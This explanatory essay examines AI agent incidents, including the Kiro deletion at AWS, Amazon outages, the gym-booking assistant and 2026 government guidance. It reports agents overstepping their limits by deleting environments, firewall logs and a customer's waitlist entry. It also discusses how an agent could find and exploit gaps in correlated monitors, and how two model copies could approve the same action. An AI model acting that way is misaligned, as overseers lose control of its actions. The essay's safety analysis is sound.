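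Conventional automation can do this kind of damage. In October 2025, a fault in DynamoDB, an AWS database service, spread through AWS. Hall (2026) explains in *AI code quality* that two automated processes had interfered with each other and erased the service's regional address. The published cause was a defect in automation, not AI-written code. Hall warns that blaming every outage on a language model hides the specific mechanism that made each one possible.

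The test can also mislead when the harm could happen in more than one way. If Kiro could also have used an administrator's token to delete the environment, narrowing the engineer's role alone would not have prevented the interruption, and neither would removing the token alone. The test would then suggest that neither the role nor the token mattered, although AWS would have had to fix both.

### Later incidents and rules at Amazon

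In March 2026 the dispute resumed, this time over Amazon's retail website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the site had four high-severity incidents in one week. One lasted about six hours and blocked checkout, account access and pricing, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*.

Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note for a meeting about the outages. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" (widespread damage) and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI that did not yet have established safeguards. Fortune (2026) cites a CNBC report that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting.

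Amazon told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an old wiki. Amazon said the real problem was that its systems let a user error have too broad an impact. As with Kiro, changing either factor would have helped, since accurate advice would have prevented the mistake and better containment would have limited the damage. But removing the agent's permission to make changes would not have prevented this incident, because the engineer made the change.

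Amazon and the press also disagree about the rules that followed. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied requiring this. Legal Insurrection's *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents* reported a temporary programme of tighter code controls.

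Amazon has since given agents more work. InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system, released in August, in which several agents can investigate incidents or migrate software without active supervision. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), written the same month by a developer on the Kiro team, describes a more restricted agent that investigates production alarms. The agent's tool calls were 96.9% read-only, and the team can put controls on the rest. In one case, the agent delivered a diagnosis less than 14 minutes after an alarm early on a Sunday morning, and the on-call engineer decided what to do. This design keeps the agent from deleting an environment on its own, but the engineer could still act on a wrong diagnosis.

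### The control account: accidents as failures of control

The control account of such failures draws on a theory of accidents that predates language models. In her 2004 paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, MIT aerospace engineer Nancy Leveson wanted accident investigations to go beyond assigning blame and cover every factor involved, including the organisation.

Traditional investigations trace a chain of events back from the damage to a root cause. Psych Safety's summary of *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* reports the paper's objection that investigators choose where to stop, and usually stop somewhere convenient. Amazon's explanation stops at a misconfigured role. An investigator could go on to ask why the role was so broad, why Kiro inherited it, and why nobody else had to approve the change.

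In Leveson's own model, as quoted in Understanding Society's *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016), accidents happen when the organisations that build and run a system do not adequately enforce "constraints on safety-related behavior", from management down to daily operations. For AWS, one constraint might be that nobody deletes a production environment without a colleague's agreement. The engineer's role or the approval process could enforce it, and managers also influence it through the work they reward. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI the engineers use. Under Leveson's model, such guidelines would count as controls because they affect which jobs engineers give to agents.

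Leveson's model also covers accidents in which no part breaks. Control, an industry magazine, quotes her as saying that accidents increasingly occur "even though nothing failed", because of how the parts interact. At AWS, the role worked as configured, and deleting and recreating an environment can be a sensible repair on a test system, but the combination was harmful on a live one. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson argued in 2026 that many standard safety tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on incomplete assumptions about what causes accidents.

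A weakness of the theory is that, for almost any accident, one can imagine a control that would have prevented it. So calling an accident a failure of control is informative only if the company could have foreseen the need for that control and reasonably put it in place. A second approval at AWS meets this standard, because the company normally required one.

#### Is safety a property of the model?

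The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link. The email may just mention an urgent deadline. A model that writes it does not see the harmful page behind the link, so it could avoid helping criminals only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the defences belong elsewhere, for example in software that scans incoming mail.

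The same reasoning applies in part to Kiro. If an agent has no information about whether an environment is live, training can't ensure that it makes the right choice. But an agent can often look this up or ask, and developers can train it to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their argument, which is mainly about misuse, applies "less strongly" to accidents. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. A model that asks before deleting anything would also protect customers who have configured their permissions badly.

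Narayanan and Kapoor developed their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect people and organisations to keep control of advanced AI, with this control becoming a growing part of people's jobs. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critical response from the AI Futures Project, quotes their point that a model needs extensive information about its user to judge the user's intentions well. Giving the model that information conflicts with least privilege, and an attacker could steal the information through the model.

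### The five risk categories of the 2026 government guidance

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced guidance on agents that it had written with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) divides the risks into five categories and gives a scenario for each:

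| Category | What it covers | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Too much access, or stolen and shared identities | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a procurement agent's broad access to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Unvetted components, or a permission check only at start-up | A support agent relies on an outdated permission, and an attacker uses it to reach billing and refunds |
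| Behaviour | Misunderstood goals, deception and prompt injection | An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them |
| Structural | Errors that spread between connected agents and tools | Agents accept another agent's invented output as true |
| Accountability | Opaque decisions and scattered logs | Several agents handle a payment wrongly, and nobody can tell which of them caused the error |

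The categories do not correspond to the three explanations of failure. The behaviour category includes both misalignment and manipulation by attackers, and several scenarios combine an attacker with excessive access. The Kiro interruption fits more than one category. The engineer's role was a privilege risk, the decision to delete the environment was a behaviour risk, and the later dispute shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility.

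Most of the recommended remedies are controls on the system. The agencies want a person to approve actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They say the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. They also recommend two of Leveson's methods, STPA for finding missing constraints in a system and CAST for investigating incidents.

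The agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out letting an agent repair a live service. Until security practices mature, they want organisations to prioritise resilience and the ability to reverse mistakes over efficiency.

In August 2026 the Australian agency applied the guidance to a case with no attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The agency linked the incident to goal misalignment, because the assistant did what its user asked in a way the user had not approved. Weak controls could also explain the incident, since a booking system that enforced its own rules would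 have refused both changes.

### The attack account: stolen Salesloft Drift tokens

In August 2025 attackers stole data through Salesloft's Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites, without having to influence a model. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift held OAuth tokens that gave it access to those records.

The attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. They used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from Salesforce customers between 8 and 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) adds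 that the attackers looked especially for secrets such as AWS keys, which could give them access to other systems.

Salesloft disclosed a security issue on 20 August and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, a step that cancelled the old tokens. The notice did not mention that attackers had already stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google warned of the theft six days later and said the attackers had not exploited any vulnerability in Salesforce.

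A better model in the chatbot would have made no difference, because the attackers presented the tokens to Salesforce directly. Tokens with less access would have reduced the loss, and cancelling them faster could have ended the theft sooner. The theft can therefore be explained by weak controls as well as by the attack. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the attack worked only because the model followed instructions in an outsider's email.

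A low error rate in normal use also gives little protection against an attacker. Suppose a flaw affects one ordinary request in a million. A company that handles 10,000 requests a day would expect to see it about once every 100 days, but an attacker who discovers the flaw can send that request 1,000 times in a day.

### The misalignment account: an agent that looks for gaps

The misalignment account extends this reasoning to the agent itself. Every set of controls has gaps that accidental errors rarely hit. An agent with its own aim has a reason to look for those gaps, and a more capable agent is more likely to find one. The company's figures for accidental errors would then underestimate the risk.

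The AI Futures Project cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides opponents in computer security into those a good password will stop and Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, which nothing will stop. Spy agencies therefore worry about their own staff's loyalty as well as passwords and permissions. The AI Futures Project argues that developers should likewise avoid creating a highly capable AI system that opposes them, because ordinary security would not contain it.

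The AI Futures Project disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor partly about how capable AI will become. It accepts that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, since it gives people time to find better solutions, but it expects AI to go well beyond that level. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. The AI Futures Project replies that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to ignore it.

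Companies have some experience with hostile insiders. A bank, for example, may require two employees to approve a large transfer in case one is a thief. The rule works because two employees seldom have the same dishonest plan, and because each risks prison. If two copies of one model fill both roles, they may favour the same action without conspiring, and the threat of punishment may not deter them.

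So far, much of the evidence for agents with conflicting aims comes from experiments such as the blackmail scenarios. Neither account of the Kiro interruption suggests that the agent had any goal other than finishing the repair.

### When two checks miss the same cases

A company that cannot make one check perfect may add another. Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of harmful actions. The share that gets past both is:

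P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, the second check misses 10% of what the first missed, so 1% of harmful actions get through. If the second check misses half of what the first missed, 5% get through. If both miss exactly the same cases, 10% get through and the second check adds nothing.

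In Anthropic's study of permission prompts in Claude Code, about 100 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would have got past both the human testers and the classifier if the two had missed commands independently. The actual number was 110, so they had a small tendency to miss the same ones. Two models with similar training might share many more mistakes. The government guidance recommends having agents check each other's outputs, but this helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

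Even independent checks give less protection against an agent that searches for gaps. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to copy a customer database out of a company, and both checks miss the same ten. An agent that picks a way at random gets through 1% of the time, but one that knows the gaps gets through every time. An agent that has to find them by trial and error will probably trigger many refusals first, so the company can suspend it after a few suspicious attempts, provided someone looks at the log.

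An additional check is usually safest when it works differently from the existing one. A second model may accept the same bad argument as the first, but a role without permission to delete an environment prevents the deletion even if nobody recognises the request as bad. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend varied defences spread across society, arguing that restricting who can obtain AI is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint.

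### How often agents overstep

Surveys suggest that incidents are common. In the Enterprise Management Associates survey, 65% of respondents said agents had acted outside their intended scope, and 29% reported a measurable effect on the organisation, according to Mascellino. In the same survey, 35.6% had caught a near miss before it did material harm. The Illumio figure was much lower, with 24% of respondents having seen an unauthorised action by AI in the past year. The surveys' questions differed, and an action can be outside an agent's intended scope without breaking a rule.

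Even if the 202 respondents were a random sample of enterprises, the 65% figure would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Cequence Security, the vendor behind the survey, benefits if companies worry about their agents. However, 47% of respondents lacked a reliable list of their agents, so some may have had incidents without noticing.

A high share of companies can also be affected even if each agent rarely oversteps. If each agent had a 2% chance of overstepping in a year, independently of the others, a company with 50 agents would have about a 64% chance of at least one incident (1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.636). The survey counts a company that had one harmless incident the same as a company that has an incident every week.

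Collections of incidents give more detail about individual cases but do not measure frequency. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* covers 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved, which is good evidence that serious trouble does not require an attacker. Because the collection excludes attacks, it cannot show whether attacks or accidents are more common. It also does not count the times agents worked without incident. Cyera, too, has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells software for supervising agents.

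Anyone who counts incidents by cause has to settle disputes like the one over Kiro. The AI Incident Database lists both the newspaper's version and Amazon's reply. A researcher who accepts Amazon's explanation would count the case as an access error, while one who accepts the newspaper's would count it as an agent's mistake. Recording both factors would avoid that choice.

A company can get more useful figures from its own logs by dividing the number of harmful actions by the number of tool calls, and by noting which single changes would have prevented each harmful action. Many companies cannot do this yet. In the Enterprise Management Associates survey, just over 46% of respondents could not easily produce a complete record of what one agent had done in the previous 30 days.
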